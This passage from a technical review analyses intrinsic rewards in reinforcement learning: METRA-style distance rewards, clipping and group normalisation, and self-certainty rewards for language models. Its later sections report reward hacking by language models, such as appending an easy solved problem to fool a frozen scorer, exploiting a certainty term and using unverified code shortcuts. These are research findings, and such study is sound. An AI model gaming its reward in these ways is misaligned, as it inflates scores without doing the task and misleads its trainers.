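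The next simplification considers only the last state of an episode, s_T. The change in φ over the episode is the sum of its changes at each step:

φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) = Σ [φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)].

This is a telescoping sum, in which every term in the middle cancels. It turns a score for the final state into a reward for each step. Finally, Park and colleagues set ψ(z) = z and choose labels whose average is zero, which removes the comparison with random labels. The reward becomes

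r = [φ(s′) − φ(s)]·z.

The label now acts as a direction, and the agent earns reward for moving that way in the space of φ.

The distance between two states is the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one to the other. With this choice, the slope limit becomes a simple rule for neighbouring states:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 whenever s′ can follow s.

If two states are k steps apart, the shortest route between them takes k steps. Each step changes φ by at most 1, so the total change is at most k.

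Training repeats a short cycle. The agent runs eight episodes, each with a random label, and stores what happened. The algorithm then samples stored transitions and adjusts φ to increase

r + λ·min{ε, 1 − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²},

where ε is 0.001. The weight λ rises when the second term is negative on average and falls when it is positive. Soft Actor-Critic then trains the policy on r.

Because z usually has only a few dimensions, φ cannot represent everything about the state. The objective is highest when φ represents whatever takes longest to change. For example, a four-legged robot can bend a knee in a few time steps but needs a whole episode to cross a field. When z had two dimensions, φ learned to represent the robot's position on the ground.

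### Where METRA's upper limit comes from

The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. If neighbouring states obey the rule, then

r ≤ ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖·‖z‖ ≤ ‖z‖.

The reward at each step is at most the length of z, so the total reward over an episode of T steps is at most T times that length. Park and colleagues scale continuous labels to length 1, which limits the total reward for a 200-step Ant episode to 200, or 87 with their discount factor of 0.99. Without the scaling, labels drawn from a Gaussian would set no such limit, since a Gaussian vector can have any length.

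The telescoping sum gives a tighter limit for many paths. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and finishes, so an agent that walks out and back receives none. With discounting, it receives a small reward because the losses come later than the gains. For γ = 0.99, ten steps out and ten back give a total of 0.91, compared with 18.2 for twenty steps in one direction.

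The Wasserstein distance has no general upper bound, because two points a distance D apart have a Wasserstein distance of D, and D can be arbitrarily large. METRA has a limit because it measures distance in time steps and ends each episode after T steps. An earlier method, LSD, uses the same form of reward with straight-line distance between states. The reward for one step can then be as large as the distance covered, so a faster robot gets more reward, and changing the units from metres to centimetres multiplies the limit by 100. Counting time steps avoids both effects but makes the total reward depend on the length of a step, so a controller that acts twice as often can get twice the reward for the same walk.

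A limit on the reward still doesn't ensure that the agent does something useful, because the distance measures how long a change takes, and some long changes are worthless. Belikov's robot could fill its notebook with one symbol under one label and another symbol under the opposite label. A page of 100 symbols is 100 steps from a blank one, so the robot could earn the maximum at every step without going anywhere.

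Changes outside the agent's control are less of a problem. A countdown passes through states many steps apart, but it runs the same way under every label. Since the labels average to zero, the expected reward from the countdown is zero, as it is for a screen of static.

Park and colleagues mention two other limitations. The distance between φ(s) and φ(s′) is the same in both directions, but travel times may not be. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 50 to climb back, φ can place the two states at most 1 apart. The reward also favours straight-line movement in the space of φ, which may leave out some behaviours.

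### What the METRA experiments tested

The tests used five simulated environments. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the agent received 29 and 18 numbers describing the robot. In the other three, a four-legged robot called Quadruped, a Humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen, it saw only 64-by-64-pixel colour images. Park and colleagues compared their method with 11 earlier ones and used eight random seeds for most results. To measure coverage, they ran 48 episodes with random labels and counted the one-unit squares that the robots entered. For HalfCheetah they counted intervals along a line, and for the kitchen, how many of six tasks the arm completed.

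Only METRA learned from images to move Quadruped and Humanoid around. DIAYN covered little ground in any of the walking environments. Methods that only seek novelty did reasonably well in the kitchen but failed to explore fully with Ant and Humanoid, whose joints can take so many positions that an agent can keep finding new ones without leaving the area.

The comparison with LSD comes closest to isolating the choice of distance, because Park and colleagues show that LSD also maximises a Wasserstein dependency measure. LSD learned to move Ant and HalfCheetah but failed when it was trained from images. The difference in brightness between two images is a poor measure of how far a robot has walked, whereas the number of time steps needed to get from one state to another does not depend on how the states are represented.

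They also tested the skills on later tasks. In five of these, a controller chose a new skill every 25 or 50 steps, and METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results over four seeds. To reach a goal g, the agent can set z to the direction of φ(g) − φ(s), without further training. This method performed best on all five goal-reaching tasks, ahead of LEXA, which was designed for reaching goals.

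The walking environments suited the method because a robot's position on the ground takes longer to change than anything else about it, and the coverage score measured position. In the image-based versions, Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the agent could tell where it was. On a plain floor, two distant places could look identical, and φ would be unable to separate them.

### Can mutual information explain METRA's success?

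Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that the mutual-information skill learning (MISL) framework largely explains these results. They first note that METRA's theory limits the change in φ for every pair of neighbouring states, whereas its algorithm uses one weight λ for all pairs and so enforces the limit only on average. After 20 million steps with Ant, ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖² averaged 0.9884 over 10,000 stored transitions, but individual values varied.

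METRA's limit on each step is therefore less strict than the derivation suggests. If only the average squared change in φ had to stay at 1, a transition that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data could change φ by as much as 100. The cut-off ε, which Zheng and colleagues leave out of their analysis because it is so small, greatly reduces this figure because it lets each short step offset long ones by at most 0.001. If λ settles so that the second term averages zero, the average excess above 1 is at most 0.001, and the same transition could change φ by at most √11 ≈ 3.3. Neither figure covers transitions the agent has not stored yet. A designer who relies on the limit should log the largest change in φ as well as the average.

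Zheng and colleagues then compare METRA's training of φ with a lower bound on the mutual information between a transition and its label, closely related to InfoNCE:

E{[φ(s′) − φ(s)]·z} − E{ln E_z′ exp([φ(s′) − φ(s)]·z′)},

where z′ is a random label. The first term is METRA's average reward. When labels of length 1 are spread evenly over all directions in d dimensions, the second is approximately ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²/(2d) for small changes in φ. METRA also penalises the squared change, so the two objectives have nearly the same shape. With d = 2, the predicted slope is 0.25, and the measured slope was 0.23. Training φ with the mutual-information bound instead of METRA's objective gave the same coverage with Ant.

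METRA, however, rewards the policy with only the first term. Zheng and colleagues found that leaving out the second term is essential, since their own method failed to discover skills when they added it to the policy's reward.

An example with two-dimensional labels suggests why. Suppose a transition moves φ exactly in the direction of z. If φ changes by 1, METRA's reward is 1 and the full mutual-information version's is 0.76. If φ changes by 10, the rewards are 10 and 2.06. The full version's reward also has no upper limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of the distance, so the agent has much less reason to go further.

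Contrastive successor features (CSF) trains φ with the mutual-information bound and the policy with METRA's reward. It multiplies the second term of the bound by ξ = 5, which also controls the scale of φ. If labels can be inferred perfectly from transitions and ξ is 1, the objective keeps rising as φ is scaled up, so no step length is optimal. With ξ = 5 and two-dimensional labels, the optimal length is about 0.41. In the tests, values of 2, 5 and 10 gave better coverage than 1 or less. CSF therefore replaces METRA's explicit constraint with a penalty, and changing ξ also changes the size of the reward.

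CSF also learns a vector that predicts the future change in φ. Multiplying this vector by z gives the expected return for any label. CSF drops three of METRA's settings and adds one.

The comparison covered METRA's five environments and a second robot arm, Robobin, with ten random seeds. CSF matched the best earlier methods for coverage in four of the six environments. It did much better than METRA on Robobin and worse on Quadruped. For reaching goals, it did better with Ant and somewhat worse with Quadruped, Humanoid and the kitchen. Neither method worked reliably in MiniHack, a game with randomly arranged rooms that the agent only partly sees.

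These results show that a designer can train φ without computing a Wasserstein distance. They don't support using mutual information as the policy's reward, since the version that used it in full failed. The form of the score also matters, because replacing [φ(s′) − φ(s)]·z with a general network or with a function of distance ruined CSF's performance. Both successful methods reward moving φ in a given direction and restrain how far φ can move in one step. That restraint makes distance in φ reflect the number of steps between states, whichever theory the designer starts from.

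### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Most newer skill-discovery work for robots keeps this form and changes the distance or the data. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) presents several earlier methods as one objective with interchangeable distances. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) adds symmetry, so that what the agent learns about moving in one direction can carry over to another. *COLLIE* (2026) guides skills towards preferred behaviour, and notes that an earlier method, DoDont, used a classifier's output probability as its distance. In that case the designer decides which states count as far apart, and the reward can be no more reliable than the classifier.

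*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) gives a variant of METRA's reward with a firm upper limit:

r = 1/(1 + σ·‖φ(s′) − φ(s) − z‖²).

This reward always lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when φ changes by exactly z, which gives each skill a target speed. But the rewards no longer cancel along a path. For example, with σ = 1 and a label of length 1, an agent earns 0.5 per step for standing still. The method mixes this reward with the original one.

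*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) found a case where METRA's reward fails. A repetitive movement brings the robot back to the same pose, so φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) and the total reward are both zero. This cancellation prevents an agent from earning reward by pacing back and forth, but it also removes the reward for useful cycles. The paper's method, which starts from recorded reference motions, therefore builds on DIAYN and its mutual-information reward. Mutual information is also still used where distance is harder to define. *UpSkill* (2026) applies it to language models to make their answers more varied.

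Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, identify two further problems with METRA. One is that as φ changes during training, an old episode may no longer match its stored label, so the agent learns from misleading examples. Their method, GenDa, relabels each stored episode with the direction from its first state to its last under the current φ. φ could then map all episodes to one direction and still fit every label, so they add a term that spreads the directions out.

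The other problem is that METRA's skills can depend on absolute position. A policy trained from one starting point behaved differently when the robot started elsewhere. To avoid this, GenDa hides from the policy much of the information that φ already contains. In tests with four seeds, GenDa had better coverage than METRA, CSF, DIAYN and another earlier method in every environment. It also learned meaningful skills for simulated dog and fish bodies, which the other methods failed to do.

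*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes a related approach, Wayfarer, which learns features u that change slowly over the agent's experience. For each feature, it trains one skill on the reward u(s′) − u(s) and another on the negative of that reward. As in METRA, the one-step rewards telescope. On a set of ten difficult Atari games, Wayfarer achieved the best results of any agent trained on a single stream of experience, with the largest gains in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*.

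Lintunen and Machado warn that a timer or passing traffic also changes slowly, so a skill could earn reward for something it doesn't influence. To counter this, Wayfarer learns its features from the information that helps predict the agent's own actions. Like Cohen and colleagues' agent, it never adds the intrinsic reward to the task reward. The intrinsic reward only trains the skills, and a separate network learns from the task reward when to use them. A large intrinsic reward therefore could not outweigh the task reward, though it could still produce useless skills.

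### When a designer has a meaningful distance

A distance-based reward is a good choice when the aim is to reach distant states and the designer can define distance. For a robot on open ground, straight-line distance between positions may be enough. In a maze, two places separated by a wall can be close in a straight line but many steps apart, so the number of steps between them is a better measure. The number of steps is also the natural measure when states are images, as long as the images show where the agent is.

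Straight-line distance over the whole state is riskier. He and colleagues point out that a state may combine positions, forces and angles, which have no common unit. If one coordinate runs from 0 to 1,000 and another from 0 to 1, the agent will earn nearly all its reward from the larger one. The designer can select or rescale coordinates, but must then decide in advance which differences matter.

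| Aim or setting | Reasonable starting point | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cover open ground | Straight-line distance between positions | The reward grows with speed and units |
| Explore a maze or learn from images | Number of time steps | One-way moves, identical-looking places |
| Learn repetitive movements | Mutual information | Skills may differ only slightly |
| Find out which hypothesis is true | Information gain | Distance between predictions is irrelevant |
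| Produce varied text | Mutual information, or a distance between meanings | A learned distance may reward odd wording |

Before training, the designer can test a proposed distance on recorded episodes. Pairs of states that are clearly far apart for the task should score higher than pairs that differ only in a joint angle, a clock or the lighting. If the distance fails this test, maximising it will train the agent to seek the wrong differences, even with a firm limit on every step. When φ is learned, the designer should repeat the test during training, because the distance changes with φ.

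## Rescaling and clipping the reward, and the evidence from language models

A designer can also keep the KL divergence or mutual information and, with a few lines of code, change only the size of the reward computed from it. The usual options are to divide the reward by its recent spread, clip it at a fixed value, or compare it with other rewards from the same group. Each can keep one huge reward from dominating training, but they differ in what the agent can learn from the other rewards.

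Suppose an agent has received eight intrinsic rewards. Seven run from 0.7 to 1.3 in steps of 0.1, and the eighth is 100. The table shows what happens to the rewards of 0.7, 1.3 and 100. "Spread" means the standard deviation of all eight.

| Treatment | 0.7 becomes | 1.3 becomes | 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the spread (32.7) | 0.021 | 0.040 | 3.05 |
| Clip at 5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the spread | −0.387 | −0.369 | 2.65 |
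| Clip at 5, then subtract the mean and divide | −0.60 | −0.15 | 2.62 |

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread would turn rewards of 0.7 and 1.3 into −1.5 and 1.5 if the large reward were absent. When the large reward is included, the two rescaled rewards are only 0.018 apart, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer one to the other. Clipping first keeps them 0.45 apart. A designer who wants both operations should therefore clip before measuring the spread, although this means choosing the clipping threshold in raw units, before the scale of the reward is known.

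### Dividing by a running spread

Exploration methods usually estimate the reward's spread over a long stretch of training. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) first tried multiplying the intrinsic reward by a fixed number between 0.001 and 1. This worked badly because the scale of the reward changed during training, so the method divides by a running standard deviation instead. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) also normalises its intrinsic rewards before computing returns.

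*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) divides each reward by the running standard deviation of the discounted sum of rewards, so that the network that predicts returns can learn quickly while the rewards keep changing. With γ = 0.99 and independent rewards, the standard deviation of that sum is about seven times that of a single reward, so each reward ends up about seven times smaller than if it were divided by the standard deviation of single rewards.

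Like VIME's division by the median, this preserves the order of the rewards at any one time but can cancel their natural decline over time. It also changes the weight of the intrinsic reward relative to the task reward whenever the spread changes.

Dividing by the spread of the rewards can also enlarge a bounded reward. An agent that has mastered 50 skills earns close to 3.91 nats at every step. If the spread is only 0.01, the division turns each reward into about 391. Subtracting the running mean first would avoid this, but it makes below-average rewards negative, which can again give an agent a reason to end its episode early.

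It also matters whether the program normalizes a reward before or after updating its running statistics. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) subtracts a moving average and divides by a moving standard deviation, each of which gives the newest value a weight of 0.01, and it does not clip the result. Suppose the moving average is 1 and the moving standard deviation is 0.2 when a reward of 100 arrives. If the program normalizes the reward before updating these statistics, the result is 99/0.2 = 495. If it updates them first, the result is 9.95, and even a larger reward could not produce a result above that.

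Updating the measured spread before rescaling also has a drawback. The large reward raises the spread from 0.2 to about 9.9, so the rescaled difference between ordinary rewards of 0.7 and 1.3 shrinks from 3 to 0.06. The spread stays above twice its usual size for about 670 more updates.

### Clipping

Clipping sets a firm limit on each reward. *Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021) rewards a program for proposing unfamiliar molecules. It subtracts a running mean from the reward, divides by a running spread, and then clips the result at a fixed value on either side of zero. With a clip at 5, the 495 in the example becomes 5, whichever order the program uses.

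Clipping removes all differences between rewards above the threshold. With a threshold of 5, rewards of 10 and 100 both become 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer the second. This is harmless if the large rewards come from a faulty sensor, but not if they mark the most important discoveries.

Clipping can also reverse a preference between two behaviours. Suppose one behaviour earns 100 once every ten steps and nothing otherwise, while another earns 4 at every step. Their average rewards per step are 10 and 4. Clipping rewards at 5 changes the averages to 0.5 and 4, so the second behaviour becomes preferable. Replacing each reward r with ln(1 + r) preserves the order of individual rewards but still reverses this preference, because it shrinks large rewards proportionally more than small ones.

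Clipping information gain causes the same problem. In Viteri and colleagues' sixteen-world example, capping each reward at 2 bits would give the agent a total reward of 2 for learning four bits at once and 3 for learning three bits one at a time, so the agent would choose to learn less.

### Normalising within a group

A language model can answer the same question many times, which allows a comparison that is harder to arrange for a robot. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes G answers to a question and a program gives each answer a score uᵢ. The training signal for answer i, its advantage, is

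Aᵢ = (uᵢ − mean of the G scores)/(spread of the G scores).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) use this formula with the model's own certainty as the score.

The formula limits every advantage, even if the scores have no limit. The G advantages add up to zero and their squares add up to G. If one advantage is A, the others must add up to −A, so their squares add up to at least A²/(G − 1). Hence A² + A²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives

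A ≤ √(G − 1).

The limit for eight answers is 2.65. The reward of 100 in the table received this value, and a reward of a million would have received it too.

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences. If eight scores differ by less than a thousandth of a nat, their advantages still have a standard deviation of 1, unless the program adds a small constant to the divisor. Noise in the scores can then influence training as much as a real difference.

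Group normalisation preserves the order of the answers within a group but removes the scale of their scores, so the advantages stay the same if the scores double during training. This solves the scale problem, but the model still learns to prefer whichever answer scores higher, so any fault in what the score rewards remains.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* applies the same formula to a whole batch of advantages, which gives a much looser limit of about 100 for a batch of 10,000 steps.

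### Self-certainty

Language models provide a test of whether a missing upper limit causes trouble, because several groups have trained the same model on bounded and unbounded rewards. The unbounded one is self-certainty. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and at each step it gives every token v in its vocabulary V a probability p(v). Self-certainty compares those probabilities with the uniform distribution U, which gives each token 1/|V|:

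KL(U‖p) = Σ (1/|V|)·log[(1/|V|)/p(v)]

= −log|V| − (1/|V|)·Σ log p(v).

The score of an answer is the average of this quantity over its tokens. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) prints the last line with both signs reversed. A program that copied this version would reward the model for being uncertain. The paper's measured values are positive, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

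Take a vocabulary of four tokens, with one likely token and three that each have probability ε.

| ε | Self-certainty, KL(U‖p), nats | Reverse direction, KL(p‖U), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 1.22 |
| 0.001 | 3.8 | 1.36 |
| 0.000001 | 9.0 | 1.39 |

The reverse direction cannot exceed log 4, or about 1.39 nats, and maximising it is the same as minimising entropy. Self-certainty has no such limit and grows by 5.2 nats each time ε is cut by a factor of a thousand. But cutting ε from one in a million to one in a billion hardly changes what the model writes, because it already almost never chose those tokens.

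In a real vocabulary, the most likely token has very little influence on self-certainty because every token counts equally in the average. With 150,000 tokens, the KL divergence in the reverse direction could not exceed 11.9 nats. Jin and colleagues measured self-certainties of 23.8 nats early in training, which would mean that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Under four different certainty rewards, self-certainty rose to between 30.6 and 36.2 nats by step 100. With a reward for passing tests, it stayed near 24.5. The lack of an upper limit therefore allowed self-certainty to grow, but by at most about half in that time.

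The direction of the divergence also changes which distribution scores higher. Suppose one model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Another gives two tokens 0.9 and almost 0.1, and the remaining two one in a million each. Self-certainty is 2.1 nats for the first model and 6.1 for the second. The reverse divergence is 1.22 nats for the first and 1.06 for the second, so it ranks the first higher. Self-certainty mostly measures how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are, so it can be high even when a few tokens are plausible. Group normalisation removes the difference in scale between the two directions but not this difference in ranking.

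### Comparing answers or raising the reward directly

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model wrote seven answers to each problem, and self-certainty was the only reward. Its accuracy on the test set MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for the same model trained on correct answers. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, but training on correct answers to the mathematics problems lowered accuracy to 8.5%.

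They then removed the comparison between answers and adjusted the network directly to raise self-certainty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The experiment changed how the score is used as well as removing group normalisation, so the collapse may not be due to leaving an unbounded reward unnormalised. With GRPO, the score only determines which answers become more likely. Direct optimisation changes the network so that the same text scores higher, which can happen by making its least likely tokens even less likely.

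An experiment with images partly separates the two explanations. *IRIS* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that writes a description and then produces an image token by token. The reward was negative self-certainty, −KL(U‖p), which cannot exceed zero. Increasing this reward directly led the model to produce meaningless images within hundreds of steps, but using GRPO with the same reward improved the images.

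The failure makes sense because the reward reaches its maximum of zero when every token is equally likely, which makes the output pure noise. Chen and colleagues say GRPO implicitly restrains the model, because it can only favour the most uncertain of the outputs the model already produces. For both the bounded and the unbounded reward, the optimisation method determined whether the model improved or collapsed.

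### Bounded rewards that collapse

Zhao and colleagues found that a bounded reward was less stable than an unbounded one, which suggests that missing upper limits are not the main danger. They kept GRPO but replaced self-certainty, which has no upper limit, with negative entropy, which is bounded. Qwen2.5-1.5B soon wrote the same character in response to every question. The 3B model reached about the same peak as with self-certainty but then declined steadily over two passes through the data, while the model trained on self-certainty held its level.

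*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison on mathematics. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with five rewards in turn, tuning the settings separately for each. Majority voting, the only one that does not use token probabilities, gives a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the model's most common answer and 0 otherwise.

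| Reward | Possible values | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0 upwards, no limit | Slow decline |
| Majority voting | 0 or 1 | Slow decline |
| Negative entropy per token | A fixed minimum up to 0 | Repetition |
| Average log-probability | No minimum, up to 0 | Repetition |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0 to 1 | Very short answers |

The failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has probability 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003. An average log-probability can instead be raised by adding highly predictable tokens. If 100 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.30, adding 100 repeated tokens at −0.01 raises the average to about −0.16. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens,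 so its formula does not rule out raising it through repetition, but the model did this less in these runs.

He and colleagues conclude that all such rewards first help and then harm, and that the settings change only when the harm begins. In a longer run with the most stable settings they could find, collapse came after about 1,000 steps. Self-certainty, however, did not collapse within one pass through the data, and its performance stayed steady with every number of answers per problem they tried, though the gains were small.

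This experiment compares how the five rewards rank answers, and on that measure the unbounded reward did better than three bounded ones. It cannot show the effect of an unbounded scale, because the training removed the scale. The default settings list GRPO with eight answers per problem, so by the formula above, no advantage could exceed 2.65 under any of the rewards.

The rewards ranked differently on code. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 6,753 programming problems with 16 answers to each. The model rewarded for passing tests scored 15.4% on LiveCodeBench at step 100. The model rewarded for self-certainty peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200, the largest fall in the main comparison. The model rewarded for negative entropy peaked at 16.6% and scored 13.9% at step 160.

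By step 100, all four certainty rewards had cut the average answer length from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. By the end of the longer runs, models trained on the three bounded rewards gave answers close to the maximum length of 8,192 tokens, with almost no variety, while training on self-certainty led to answers of about 600 tokens.

These results are weak evidence against the unbounded reward. The self-certainty run lasted 30 to 50 steps longer than the others, and its accuracy was still falling. The ranking of the rewards also depended on the settings. When the program used each batch of answers for three rounds of updates instead of one, accuracy with negative entropy fell to 8.3%, below the 9.2% with self-certainty. If Jin and colleagues normalised the scores within each group, as is usual with GRPO, no advantage exceeded 3.9, even with the unbounded reward.

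### Certainty and correctness

A simpler explanation for the failures than scale is that a model can be certain of a wrong answer. He et al. trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its original answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, training changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse.

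Their analysis of majority voting shows how a reward of at most 1 can still make a model converge on a single answer. A common form of training applies a penalty of strength β when the model moves away from a reference model. If the reference is the current model, the optimal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer with probability 40% would rise to 64% after one round and 99% after five, because each round starts where the last one ended. Actual updates move only part of the way each round, but in the same direction.

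An upper limit on the reward helps more if the reference is always the original model. The odds can then change by a factor of at most e^(1/β) in total, which would hold the example at 64%, whereas an unbounded reward sets no such limit. In practice, though, the limit may be far too loose. Zhao et al. and He et al. both tried β = 0.005, which gives a factor of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its score by lowering the probability of its own unlikely tokens. After about 100 updates, it learned to raise its score by adding an easy problem and its solution to the end of each answer, because the frozen copy had very high self-certainty on that text. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in the same test when the scorer changed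 along with the model.

A designer can check for this fault by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers on a small set of problems with known solutions. Jin and colleagues found that training on self-certainty raised both sets of scores and made them harder to tell apart than training on tests did. On MATH500, however, Zhao and colleagues found that their method separated right from wrong answers better than training on correct answers did. Whatever its size, the reward is still useful while it separates right from wrong answers this well, but a model can learn little more from it once the scores are as hard to tell apart as Jin and colleagues found.

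Image generation is the clearest example, because the useful direction is reversed and the reward works when it favours low self-certainty. When Chen and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on outside judgements of image quality, its self-certainty on image tokens fell. High certainty tended to go with plain, uniform pictures. Using negative self-certainty as the only reward raised the score on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.38 for training on four outside reward models. When fifteen people chose the best of three images for each of 100 prompts, they picked the image from the model trained on negative self-certainty 45% of the time, the externally trained model's 42% and the original model's 13%. Rewarding high self-certainty on the image tokens rapidly made the images worse.

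Chen and colleagues also compared the two KL directions and found that −KL(U‖p) did better than −KL(p‖U). Both rewards have a maximum of zero, but the first has no minimum, while the second cannot fall below −log|V|. The comparison therefore does not test the effect of a missing upper limit, and group normalisation had removed the difference in scale between the two rewards. The result does agree with the results on mathematics that KL(U‖p) gives a more useful ranking than entropy.

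### Adding certainty to a task reward

Scale matters more when certainty is only part of the reward. *Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and adds a certainty term with a weight of 0.05. The term is positive on problems the model usually solves and negative on those where it fails more than 40% of the time, to encourage it to try something new.

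In their first experiments, the model exploited the certainty term. To keep it from producing extreme log-probabilities, they normalised certainty within each group and then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. This is the most direct report of trouble with the size of a certainty reward, but it is only a few sentences long and includes no run without the rescaling. Their printed formula also gives higher certainty to less likely answers, the reverse of what they describe. Their example values of 33 and 35 look like self-certainties, so a designer can't rely on the printed formula.

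Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 makes the earlier normalisation unnecessary, because it cancels any shift and any positive scale factor. It does not solve the outlier problem, however. For the eight rewards at the start, it maps the lowest to 0, 1.3 to 0.006 and 100 to 1.

The certainty term never exceeds 0.05 in size, so a correct answer always scores higher than an incorrect one. But GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are correct, the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and certainty can shift an advantage by only about 0.1. If every answer is wrong, the task reward is the same for all and only certainty varies. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight of 0.05, and certainty alone can produce an advantage of up to 3.9 in a group of 16. A designer who wants the weight to limit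 certainty's effect in every group can subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

The combined method raised accuracy from 15.9% to 17.2% on one set of competition problems and from 14.6% to 17.5% on another, and made almost no difference on MATH-500. The model had also begun to use program code as an unverified shortcut. Rescaling certainty would not have fixed this, so Li and colleagues had to give a reward of zero to any answer that contained code.

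Zhao and colleagues normalised certainty and correctness separately and averaged the two advantages. This scored 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below the 63.6% for correctness alone. Training on certainty first and then correctness scored 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes on correctness. Jin and colleagues found no such benefit for code. Switching to test-based rewards after 50 steps of self-certainty gave 15.1%, about the same as starting from scratch, and switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%. A designer who uses certainty as a warm-up has to switch before answers start to get shorter.

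### Isolating the effect of the upper limit

A cleaner test would put an upper bound on the reward without changing the ranking of answers. For example, a designer could replace each answer's self-certainty c with 1 − e^(−c/20), which increases with c but stays between 0 and 1. If each question had two answers, group normalisation would turn both the original and the bounded scores into advantages of 1 and −1, so training would be identical. In larger groups, only the relative gaps between the scores would differ.

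A test of the bounded and unbounded versions would have to skip dividing by the group's spread, since a missing limit could matter there. It would still subtract the group mean, which keeps the rest of GRPO unchanged. Both versions should start with advantages of the same average size, so that one does not learn faster for that reason alone, and should run for the same number of steps. If the unbounded version then collapsed sooner, the missing limit would be the likely cause. None of these studies ran that comparison.
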